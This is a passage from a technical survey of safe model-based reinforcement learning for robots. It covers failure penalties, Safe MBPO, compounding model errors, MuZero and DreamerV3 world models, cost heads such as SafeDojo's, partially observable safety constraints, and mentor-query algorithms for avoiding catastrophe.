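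They then treat a failure as a state the agent never leaves, with a reward of −C at every step from then on. Let rewards lie between r_min and r_max. The best an agent can hope for after an unsafe action is the maximum reward for H steps, followed by −C forever:

[ r_max (1 − γᴴ) − C γᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

The worst it can get after a safe action, if it stays safe, is the minimum reward forever, which is r_min / (1 − γ). Every safe action beats every unsafe one if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives

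C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, H = 10 and γ = 0.99, C only has to exceed about 0.11. The agent receives this penalty at every step forever, so it adds up to a discounted total of about 11. With γ = 0.5 the threshold rises to 1,023, because such heavy discounting gives little weight to a failure ten steps away.

This derivation assumes that the agent knows the dynamics. For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues prove a weaker result. Suppose the model outputs a set of possible next states that always contains the true one, and the agent values each action by the worst state in the set. If some action has a worst-case value of at least r_min / (1 − γ), then the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. But far from the data, where a hazard the agent has never met is likely to be, the set must be large to guarantee that it contains the true next state.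 Then perhaps no action meets the condition, and the theorem does not identify a safe action.

The proofs also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which rules out the slippery ledge. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics in an appendix, without experiments. In this extension, an action is acceptable if, after taking it, the agent can keep its chance of ever failing below p. They assume that any other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty requires qγᴴ to be greater than p, but they also note that q cannot be greater than p. The sketch therefore seems to need a further assumption, such as a clear gap in risk between acceptable actions and all others. Such a gap makes sense because no penalty can reliably separate two actions that are almost equally dangerous.

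### Fewer falls in practice

Thomas and colleagues tested Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, which is MBPO with this penalty added. It predicts ten steps ahead and sets C from the rewards observed so far. Taking the worst case over the ensemble made the agent too cautious to explore, so the algorithm averages over the ensemble instead, and the theorem therefore does not cover it.

Thomas and colleagues used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each earned reward for moving forward. An episode ended in failure if the robot fell or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground. Three of these tasks normally include a bonus for staying upright. They removed it so that the reward would not already contain the safety requirement.

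The comparison included four model-free safety methods. One switches to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger, another rejects actions that a learned critic rates as too risky, and all four learn their estimates of risk from experience. Over five runs of each algorithm, the model-based agent earned similar or higher rewards "with a fraction of the violations". Thomas and colleagues plot reward against the cumulative number of failures but do not tabulate the counts. Plain MBPO learned about as quickly as the safe version but failed more often. A larger C reduced failures further but slowed learning.

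These results show how often an agent fails, but not whether it can avoid its first failure. The algorithm first collects data by taking random actions, which soon topple a robot like the hopper, so the model learns about falling from real falls.

*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for a similar comparison. The agent searches at each step, and its designers give it a separate cost function. In its simplest form, it samples 100 random action sequences, predicts ten steps of each, and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. It then chooses the remaining sequence with the highest predicted reward.

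In one of their tasks, the highest rewards are in the unsafe zone. A motor swings a double pendulum, and the reward is the height of its tip, from 0 to 4, but any height above 3 is unsafe. The table gives the average reward late in training and the share of time the pendulum spent in the unsafe zone, with 90 per cent confidence intervals. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO are model-free methods with a limit on safety violations.

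| Method | Reward | Time in unsafe zone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model, random search, cost ignored | 2.07 | 24.8 ± 8.3 |
| Model, random search, cost used | 1.35 | 1.1 ± 1.05 |
| Model, more elaborate search, cost used | 1.64 | 1.1 ± 1.22 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.94 | 3.7 ± 1.94 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.02 | 4.2 ± 2.0 |
| CPO | 0.94 | 5.43 ± 1.74 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the planner takes the cost into account. The planner that ignored it spent a quarter of its time in the unsafe zone because the reward was highest there. Removing the −100 would make the drop a new harm, and the ledge robot would step forward for the same reason.

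The advantage over the model-free methods is less certain, because the interval for random search with cost overlaps slightly with that of PPO-Lagrangian. On the other task, an ordinary pendulum with a forbidden range of angles, random search with cost spent 0.35 per cent of its time in the unsafe range, against 1.3 to 2.1 per cent for the model-free methods, but the intervals all overlap. The advantage in data efficiency is much clearer, as the model-free methods needed at least ten times as many steps on the real system.

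### Errors that grow with each step

A long rollout feeds predictions back into the model many times, so a small early error affects every later input. Suppose a model adds 1 centimetre of error to a robot's predicted position at each step, and the robot's dynamics enlarge any existing error by 10 per cent per step. After 10 steps, the prediction is off by 16 centimetres, and after 50 steps by more than 11 metres. Before step 50, the predicted states will probably have drifted into regions unlike the training data, where each new prediction adds more than 1 centimetre of error.

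Janner shows a learned model's errors accumulating over a 450-step rollout of a simulated robot. The real motion is a regular wave, but the predicted motion gradually loses that shape while the model's uncertainty grows. A designer who checked only one-step accuracy would miss this problem. A more useful test is to replay real action sequences that the model did not train on and plot the error against the number of steps predicted.

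MBPO keeps its rollouts short for this reason. Its theory gives a lower bound on how well a policy will do in the real environment, given how well it does in the model. Longer rollouts tighten the part of the bound that reflects the difference between the current policy and the older ones that collected the data, but they loosen another part in proportion to the model's error. The best rollout length therefore depends on how accurate the model is.

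Avoiding a hazard can require a longer rollout than the model can predict accurately. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared takes 4 seconds to stop. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the agent has to predict 40 steps ahead to see whether braking will prevent a collision. A planner that looks ten steps ahead covers only one second, so it will not predict the collision until it is too late to stop. Thomas and colleagues want rollouts longer than the time from an irrecoverable state to the failure, but they note that longer rollouts give errors more opportunity to compound.

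Designers can ease the conflict by making each step longer or by adding a learned value at the end of each rollout to estimate the reward that would follow. But if that value comes only from real experience, it will not account for a hazard the agent has never met, which is the difficulty described in the previous section.

### Plans that exploit mistakes

A planner compares the predicted outcomes of many plans and picks the plan with the best prediction. This favours plans whose outcomes the model overestimates, even if the model is right on average.

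The ledge is an extreme example, in which the model is perfect. Suppose a planner scores each candidate sequence with 20 simulated copies of the robot, as PETS does. The chance that none of the 20 slips is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent, in which case the forward step appears to be worth +2. This error is tolerable for a single candidate. But if 100 candidates begin with a forward step and the planner simulates each one separately, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one of them shows no slip, and the planner will then choose it. Using more copies, or the same random draws for every candidate, largely removes this problem.

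Errors in the model are harder to remove, because more simulation reproduces them exactly. Suppose a robot is choosing among 100 untried routes of equal worth, and its model's estimates are typically off by 10 points in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-looking route will appear about 25 points better than it is, on average. With 1,000 routes, the overestimate grows to 32 points, so a more thorough search makes the problem worse. If one route crosses a frozen pond that the model represents as floor, the robot will prefer that route because of the model's error.

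One sign that a planner is exploiting errors in its learned model is that the gap between predicted and actual reward is larger for the plans it chooses than for random plans. Another is that the agent performs worse when it has more time to plan. The model's average accuracy on old data can remain high despite these errors, because those data include few of the states in the plans the agent now chooses.

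In ordinary tasks the error tends to correct itself. The robot tries the attractive route, finds that it is bad, and adds the result to its data, so the next model is more accurate there. PETS relies on this each time it refits the model. If the route is fatal, the correction comes too late.

Ensembles reduce the damage, because several networks are unlikely to make the same mistake about an unfamiliar state. Chua and colleagues found that, of the models they compared, ensembles of networks that predict a variance generally did best, and single networks that predict only one outcome did worst. They also warn that the predicted variance can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data, which can mislead the planner. Even when predictions are averaged over an ensemble, one network that predicts a very good outcome can raise a bad plan's score, so some methods subtract a penalty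 where the networks' predictions differ.

### Models that predict only reward and value

All the models so far predict states, such as the position and speed of a robot. MuZero, an algorithm that DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), instead compresses the agent's observations into a list of numbers, the latent state, and learns how each action changes that list. From each latent state it predicts the reward, the value and the action the agent is likely to choose. It then plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible futures, mostly along the promising branches.

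MuZero trains its model by running it through a few steps of real past experience. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the rewards that followed plus an estimate of later rewards, and the predicted action with the choices that the search favoured. Training does not check whether the latent state matches the real state, so the network does not have to learn details that do not affect the task, such as the pattern on a wall.

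In the corridor, a harmless slip changes neither the reward nor the value, so a model trained there can ignore slipping and still predict both perfectly. At the ledge, the same model will predict a coin. MuZero plans with a learned model, but that model can contain as little information about the slip rate as a Q-learning table. The model would have to represent slips to predict the right value for every action at the ledge, but nothing in its training data requires it to.

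A second difficulty is that a designer cannot easily apply a test for failure, like the one Thomas and colleagues use, to a latent state with no fixed meaning. If breaking a vase carried no penalty during training, the latent state may not record whether the vase is broken. In that case, the planner could not check its predictions for broken vases, and adding the penalty later would require new training.

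He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurate these models are even about value. They trained 30 agents each on Cart-Pole and Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They made all three environments deterministic, so chance could not explain the errors. For the agent's own policy, the predicted rewards were almost exactly right over short rollouts but got steadily worse over longer ones, up to the five- or ten-step limit used in training.

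They then took states the agents had visited and evaluated every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error on that sequence. In Cart-Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner with such a model may fail to identify a good plan even when it evaluates one.

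He and colleagues tested how much this matters for planning by removing MuZero's learned guidance, so that the search treated all actions equally, and replacing the learned value at the end of each branch with random rollouts. This search worked with the true dynamics, but with the learned model it did noticeably worse in Cart-Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. MuZero normally avoids the problem because its learned policy steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

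At the ledge, the familiar action is the dangerous one, so that habit doesn't protect the robot. The robot has walked down the whole corridor by stepping forward, so its learned policy will probably suggest another forward step, and the robot will spend most of its search on that step.

None of these experiments involved a hazard the agent had not met, and they measured errors in predicted reward, so the argument about missing slips is based on how MuZero is trained. He et al. also caution that their results may not apply to versions with additional training goals. One such version is EfficientZero, which adds a penalty when the predicted latent state differs from the one computed from the next real observation (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*). This should make the model's predictions more consistent from step to step, but it does not force the latent state to include slips, because the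 two states can match just as well if both omit them. He et al. expect that models trained to reconstruct their observations may generalise better from small amounts of data, but they did not test any.

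## Recurrent latent world models

MuZero's latent state can omit harmless slips because MuZero is trained to predict only rewards, values and actions. A model that must also reconstruct the agent's observations is less likely to omit them. A slip in the corridor jolts the view from the robot's camera, so a model whose latent state omits the slip will reconstruct the wrong image. Recurrent state-space models are trained this way. They also carry a memory of earlier observations, which the robot needs when its current view does not show the danger. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the version in DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy on rollouts inside the model.

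### One step of the model

The model's internal state has two parts. The deterministic memory h is a list of numbers that the network computes from the past without any randomness. The random latent state z is a sample from a probability distribution, and it represents what the past leaves open. With this split, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, the model can predict a range of futures while still carrying information forward through time. Each step has four stages:

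1. The network updates its memory from the old memory, the old latent state and the last action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. From hₜ alone, before the new observation arrives, it predicts a probability distribution for the latent state. A sample from this distribution is its guess, ẑₜ.
3. An encoder takes the new observation xₜ together with hₜ and outputs a corrected distribution, from which the model draws zₜ.
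4. Small networks called heads take hₜ and zₜ and predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation itself.

*When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) calls the distribution predicted before the observation the prior and the corrected distribution the posterior, as in statistics.

Suppose the robot has just taken a step in the corridor. The prior might give a slip a probability of 0.2. When the camera image arrives, the posterior puts almost all the probability on the outcome it shows. A rollout has no image to correct the prior, so the model continues from a state sampled from the prior, and the robot slips in about one predicted step in five.

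DreamerV3 has no head that predicts cost, but designers can add one that takes the same hₜ and zₜ and learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe. If failures end episodes, the existing head that predicts whether the episode continues already gives some information about hazards. But ending the episode is a poor substitute for a penalty, because its effect depends on the rewards the agent would otherwise receive. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, an endless reward of 1 per step is worth about 333, so an agent earning that reward would lose a lot from a fall that ends the episode. An agent that loses 1 point per step would gain from the same fall, because it would stop losing points.

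The reward head is a more serious problem. In the earlier ledge example, the designers wrote the −100 into the planner's reward function. DreamerV3 learns its reward head from rewards the agent has received, and a robot that has never fallen has never received a −100. Its model could correctly predict the view from the bottom of the drop and still assign it a reward of 0. A learned reward therefore makes the fall a new harm as well as a new situation, unless the designers supply the penalty or labelled examples of it.

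### The training loss

Training uses sequences of recorded observations, actions and rewards, and adjusts all parts of the model together to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The prediction loss, L_pred, is low when the heads assign high probability to the observations, rewards and episode endings that occurred. The dynamics loss, L_dyn, trains the model to predict the encoder's output by moving the prior towards the posterior. It measures the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the prior assigns less probability to the latent states that are likely under the posterior. The representation loss, L_rep, uses the same divergence but adjusts the encoder to make the latent states easier to predict.

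A latent state that records nothing is the easiest to predict. L_pred counteracts this because the heads need information to reconstruct the image, but it does little to preserve small details. A warning light that covers 4 by 4 pixels of a 128-by-128 image takes up only 0.1 per cent of it, so leaving the light out barely changes the reconstruction error. Hafner and colleagues note that earlier world models needed a different weight on L_rep for complex scenes than for simple games in which single pixels matter.

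DreamerV3 uses one setting for both. It gives L_rep a small weight and stops training on the gap when the gap is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). This protects information in the latent state but can distort the model's probabilities. Suppose a slip is the only unpredictable event and the encoder always identifies it. A model that correctly gives a slip a probability of 0.2 has a dynamics loss of 1.61 when the robot slips and the minimum of 1 when it does not, or 1.12 on average. A model that wrongly predicts 0.4 gets the minimum of 1 in both cases. The wrong probability therefore gives the lower average loss. The distortion disappears if other unpredictable parts of the scene already keep the gap above 1 nat, but a designer who relies on the model's probabilities should compare them with observed frequencies.

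### Training a policy in imagination

DreamerV3 trains two further networks on the model's rollouts, which the literature calls imagined. The actor chooses actions and the critic estimates values, and both take hₜ and zₜ as input. Each rollout starts from a state that the model has inferred from recorded experience. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next state, reward and continuation flag c, and the cycle repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps. The agent then works backwards from the end of the rollout to compute a return for each step:

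Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁ ]

Here vₜ is the critic's estimate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the rollout relative to that estimate. When the model predicts that the episode has ended, c is 0 and the return excludes later rewards. The last return is the critic's estimate, which accounts for rewards beyond the horizon. Training moves the critic towards these returns and makes the actor more likely to repeat actions whose return was higher than the critic's estimate.

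DreamerV3 updates its actor with a policy gradient, but as in Dyna, the actor learns from falls that happen inside the model. In the real environment, DreamerV3 chooses actions with the trained actor, without searching ahead.

DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a logarithm so that it can handle tasks with very different rewards. In the ledge example, a return of +2 becomes 1.10 and a return of −100 becomes −4.62. A network trained to predict a single compressed number would settle near the average, 0.8 × 1.10 − 0.2 × 4.62 = −0.04, which converts back to a return of about −0.05. Stepping forward would then be rated almost the same as turning back. The critic avoids this error by predicting a probability for each of many possible returns and then averaging the uncompressed values, which gives the correct −18.4.

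The rollouts start from states the agent has visited and last 16 steps, so they never reach a hazard more than 16 steps from every visited state. The critic can extend the agent's foresight by passing a loss back from one rollout to another, but only after some rollout has reached the hazard.

### What memory adds

Suppose that the end of the corridor now looks the same whether or not there is a drop, and that 5 per cent of such corridors have one. Without a drop, the step forward is worth +2, because a slip does no harm. A robot that judges by its present view calculates

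0.05 × (−18.4) + 0.95 × 2 = +0.98

and steps forward. Given what it can see, this is the right choice, and it still leads to a fall in one corridor out of 100.

Now suppose every corridor with a drop has a warning sign, which the robot passed 20 steps earlier. A robot that remembers the sign assigns the step a value of −18.4 and turns back. If there was no sign, it collects the coin. It never falls, and its average reward per corridor rises from 0.98 to 1.9. Even an unreliable sign can be useful, because the robot should turn back whenever the probability of a drop is above about 10 per cent.

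The model will remember the sign only if doing so improved later predictions during training. This can happen even if the robot has never fallen. If it has seen drops from a safe distance after passing other signs, remembering a sign helps the model predict the view of the drop. A model trained only on reward would get no such benefit from these sightings. The training sequences must also be long enough to include both the sign and the drop. If the two are 20 steps apart, a 16-step sequence cannot contain both. With 64-step sequences placed at random, 44 out of every 64 that include the drop also include the sign.

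It is less clear how well these models remember over longer periods. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that poor long-term memory may explain why DreamerV3 only occasionally finds a diamond in the video game Minecraft. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamerV3 finds diamonds reliably, but the paper counts every trained agent that ever finds one, even if that agent fails in most games. The memory explanation is a conjecture, since an agent can also fail at such a long task for other reasons.

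### From PlaNet to Dreamer 4

*Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) traces the approach back through David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which combined an image compressor with a recurrent network to simulate simple visual environments. PlaNet (2019) introduced the recurrent state-space model and used it to plan from camera images. The first Dreamer (2020) trained an actor and critic on imagined rollouts. DreamerV2 (2021) was the first agent trained in imagination to outperform humans at Atari games. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV2's main change was to replace the bell-curve distributions in the random latent state with categories. Categories suit events that either happen or don't, such as a slip.

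DreamerV3 made the method easier to apply. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including robot control and Atari, and it outperformed methods that specialists had tuned for particular domains. It was also, to their knowledge, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations, though it learned this and the other tasks by practising them.

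In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to collect diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded play, without practising in the game itself. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 did substantially better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had also learned from recordings, and it used a hundredth of the data. It replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, which has direct access to earlier frames, so its memory works differently from DreamerV3's.

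Training has three phases. First, the model learns to predict video frames, using the players' actions where these were recorded. Next, it learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Finally, reinforcement learning improves the policy on rollouts that start from recorded scenes, with a penalty for straying far from the players' behaviour.

The designers also prevent the frame predictions from depending directly on the agent's task. If the recordings mostly showed successful players, a model with access to the task could learn to predict success whatever the agent did, which would make it useless for detecting dangerous actions.

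Hafner and colleagues argue that learning from recordings is valuable for robots because practice with a half-trained robot is often unsafe. This approach prevents accidents during training, but the agent can learn from other people's mistakes only if the recordings show them. If a hazard is missing from the recordings, the model has to predict it in rollouts from related events, and the agent has no chance to correct a wrong prediction before it acts in the real world.

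### Adding a cost signal

Dreamer maximises reward, so designers who want to limit harm separately from reward have to add a cost. LAMBDA (2022), by Yarden As and colleagues, did this with a Bayesian method that accounts for uncertainty about the world model. SafeDreamer (2024) combined Dreamer with a planner that searches for action sequences whose predicted cost stays below a limit.

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) credit SafeDreamer with the best results on image-based tasks in Safety Gym, but add that Dreamer-based methods perform poorly when there are many continuous variables to control. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) find that existing safe methods complete fewer tasks and exceed their cost limits when the tasks are long. Both papers come from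 the same group and promote competing methods, so their criticisms need independent confirmation.

Like Thomas and colleagues, Gorbov and colleagues begin with random actions in the environment. They use 30,000, which would put a real robot at risk. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids this risk by getting its accident data from a simulator. It trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its world model is a video generator adapted to predict eight frames at a time from the robot's planned actions. One output head uses the predicted frames to estimate whether the task is succeeding, and a second estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. For each starting scene, the method compares 16 imagined attempts and makes the better ones more likely, using an adjustable weight on cost as in PPO-Lagrangian.

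In the test tasks, a robot arm must move household objects past an obstacle. At Level I, the obstacle is close to the target object. At Level II, it is further away, in the path of the movement, and none of the policies trained on that arrangement. The starting policy, OpenVLA-OFT, imitates collision-free demonstrations. AEGIS adds a geometric safety filter to it, SafeVLA adds model-free training with a cost limit, and WMPO trains in a world model without a cost. Safe success means finishing the task without touching the obstacle. The collision figures are averages over the 16 tasks at each level.

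| Policy | Level I: safe success (%) | Level I: episodes with a collision (%) | Level II: safe success (%) | Level II: episodes with a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 39.0 | 36.1 | 43.4 | 29.4 |
| AEGIS | 28.5 | 18.5 | 30.5 | 11.5 |
| SafeVLA | 45.0 | 28.8 | 49.5 | 24.1 |
| WMPO | 44.9 | 35.6 | 46.1 | 31.8 |
| SafeDojo | 53.3 | 27.3 | 49.6 | 26.3 |

SafeDojo has a clear lead in safe success at Level I, but it collides almost as often as the model-free SafeVLA, so most of its advantage comes from completing more tasks. At Level II, where the obstacles are in new places, its lead shrinks to about 0.1 percentage points and it collides slightly more often than SafeVLA. These results do not show that imagined rollouts help a robot avoid familiar obstacles in a new arrangement. AEGIS has by far the fewest collisions but completes only about a third of the tasks.

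Collisions were also familiar from training, since half of the 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of four tasks included one. Another experiment, on a single task, casts doubt on how much the cost head gains from predicting future states. Safe success was 48 per cent when the cost head received the current latent state and the planned actions, 50 per cent when predicted future states were added, and 36 per cent when it received only those predictions. Errors in the predictions may have cancelled out much of their value.

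The results on real robots are more favourable. The real-world training data consisted of 50 collision-free demonstrations of each task, so all the information about harm came from simulation. Over five tasks with ten trials each, SafeDojo achieved safe success in 70 per cent of trials, against 36 per cent for SafeVLA. WoVR, another world-model method but one without a cost signal, finished 66 per cent of its trials but only 22 per cent without hitting the obstacle. With 50 trials per method, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gaps are large. The results suggest that a robot can learn about a harm in simulation and avoid it in reality, at least when the two settings are similar.

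### What the latent state can lose

A cost head can use only what the latent state contains. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies two ways that important information can be missing. In an estimation gap, the agent cannot tell from its observations whether the system is failing now. In a prediction gap, as with the hidden drop without a warning sign, the agent can recognise a failure once it happens but cannot predict it.

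To study the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues used a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary camera shows melting but not temperature. They trained two Dreamer-style models on the same 180 recorded trajectories, one with ordinary images only and the other with infrared images as well. Each model supported a safety filter, which takes over from the robot's normal policy when it predicts a failure. The filter whose model was trained with infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the other failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

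To test for a prediction gap, the robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can see spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full. The world model used a transformer and three frames of history. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A second model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

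Kim and colleagues propose a measure for each gap. The first is the fraction of uncertainty about whether the situation is safe that disappears once the model has encoded an observation. They estimate it by training a linear probe on the encoder's output, which gives a lower bound because a better classifier might extract more. For the wax, the ordinary camera scored 0.22 and the infrared camera 0.80. Plain accuracy made the two look much closer, at 87 and 97 per cent. For the rice, the ordinary camera scored 0.96 because it shows a spill clearly after it happens.

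For the second measure, the model receives three frames, predicts 16 steps without further observations, and classifies the outcome as safe or unsafe. On the wax task, the camera-only model was right 83 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the sequences were safe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would have done better. Most of the model's errors were false alarms, including one sequence in which it predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. If a filter predicts overheating whether or not the robot lifts the pan, it cannot identify lifting as the safer action.

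On the rice task, both models scored almost the same on this second measure when averaged over all sequences. The difference appeared only in the sequences where they disagreed, and the model with touch classified about three-quarters of those correctly. A model can therefore have a good average score and still fail on the few cases that matter.

In one simulation, an estimation gap had a worse consequence. A vehicle heated up inside a hot zone, but the camera showed the damage only after the vehicle left. The filter trained on camera images learned to keep the vehicle inside, where it overheated without any visible sign of failure. The filter trained on infrared images learned to steer it out in time. Memory might have helped by tracking how long the vehicle had been in the zone, but the starting heat varied, and the rollouts used to train the filter began from only five steps of history.

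The remedy for the wax task uses the infrared camera only during training. The model receives ordinary images but must also reconstruct the infrared ones. This training cannot add information to an ordinary image, and the first measure stayed low, at 0.15. But predictions improved, and the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It usually acted earlier than the filter with infrared input, and at more variable temperatures. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, though it still could not determine the wax's temperature.

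For the rice task, the robot stops when the predicted probability of a spill reaches a threshold. Kim and colleagues lowered this threshold without changing the model. They used 50 recorded spills to choose a value at which the robot would fail to stop about 12 per cent of the movements that cause a spill. This value was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. With either model, the robot then spilled rice in 14 per cent of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the robot completed the movement in 60 per cent of trials with touch but only 18 per cent without it.

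The guarantee behind this threshold depends on future spills resembling the recorded ones. The method can make a robot more cautious about a failure the robot has already caused, but it cannot set a threshold for one the robot has never encountered, because it needs recorded examples.

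## Where knowledge of an unmet danger can come from

If nobody has recorded examples of a hazard, an agent's knowledge of it may come from data about something similar, an assumption its designers built in, or advice.

### Paradise or disaster

If none of these bears on an untried action, no learning method can tell whether the action is disastrous. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that an agent that learns only by trying things cannot predict whether a new action leads to paradise or disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

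If the two results are swapped, the agent still has the same information, so it chooses in the same way. If it takes the first action with probability p, it reaches Hell with probability p in one of these worlds and 1 − p in the other, and one of those numbers is at least a half. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so a planner with a world model does no better here than a Q-learning table. The agent can rely on standing still only if it knows that standing still is safe, which is already knowledge about danger.

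Some theoretical work avoids the problem by how it defines success. A common measure compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. An agent in Hell scores perfectly by that measure, because nothing it does there makes any difference. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's rewards with those of a mentor who started from the same initial state, so an agent in Hell keeps falling further behind a mentor in Heaven.

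*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that, for any event, an agent that satisfies the more lenient measure will with probability 1 either cause it or permanently lose the ability to. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated. To satisfy this measure, the agent's policy must eventually become as good as the best one available from its current position, in every computable environment. The proof assumes that no course of action gives near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

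### How much help is enough

An agent with access to a mentor can learn what to do at the edge of a drop without stepping over it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell study how often it has to ask. In their model, the agent sees an input at each step and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows the action they would take. Each step has a payoff μ, the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened so far. The probability of surviving all T steps is the product of the payoffs, so an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has about 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 steps. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether an accident happened but not how likely it was.

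An agent that always asks is safe but never becomes independent. To ask less often, it must carry answers over from one input to another, and Plaut and colleagues assume that it can. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. They call this local generalization. With L = 0.5, copying the mentor's answer from an input at a distance of 0.1 costs at most 5 percentage points of safety.

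The first theorem shows that this is still not enough if the rate of asking falls to zero over time. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain not to survive, even though the mentor is certain to. The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer in one section gives no information about the rest. The agent asks in only a small share of the sections and has to guess in the others.

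For example, with L = 1 and 1,000 sections, a wrong guess raises the probability of dying by 0.00025 on average. An agent that guesses wrong half the time then has about a 29 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Over a million steps, with about 31,600 sections, each mistake adds much less risk, but the agent makes so many more mistakes that its chance of survival falls to about 2 per cent.

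The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. A class is simple in this sense if it can produce only a limited number of arbitrary patterns of answers. Under some measures of simplicity, the inputs must also be reasonably spread out. Given these assumptions, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both go to zero as the number of steps grows.

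The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It queries the mentor at random moments and reduces the weights of policies that chose a different action, which keeps the number of mistakes small. At each step it samples a policy according to the weights and finds the action that policy proposes. It then looks up the nearest stored input at which the mentor took that action. If that input is too far from the current one, the algorithm queries the mentor. This distance check limits the harm from each mistake.

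A robot using this algorithm would reach the ledge with many examples from the corridor in which the mentor stepped forward. If its description of the scene includes the drop ahead, none of those examples is close to the new scene, so it asks the mentor, who turns it back. But the description used by the robot trained on carpet may omit the floor covering. If that robot has already met carpeted ledges where the mentor stepped forward safely, the bare ledge closely matches those examples and the robot doesn't ask. The algorithm needs neither the value of L nor information about how the scene is encoded, but the distances it uses must reflect danger.

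Plaut, Zhu and Russell dealt only with avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible moves and no resets. Over T steps, the amount by which the agent's reward falls short of the mentor's and the number of questions it asks both grow at most roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. The average of each per step is therefore at most roughly T^(−1/(2n+2)), which shrinks as T grows.

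This factor shrinks slowly as the agent takes more steps. Ignoring constants, after a million steps it is 0.03 in one dimension but 0.53 in ten, and getting it down to 0.01 in ten dimensions would take 10⁴⁴ steps. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, because the number of steps needed grows so quickly with dimension and because the algorithm relies on perfect distances and a full view of the state. They expect that starting from an existing data set would help a great deal, since the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space.

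The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor believes that water puts out burning oil, the agent will learn to pour water on it. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better not to attempt an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

### Pessimism about events without precedent

Like Amodei and colleagues, Cohen and Hutter (2020) start from the fact that designers cannot list every danger in a complex environment. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, they propose an agent that is wary of anything that has never happened.

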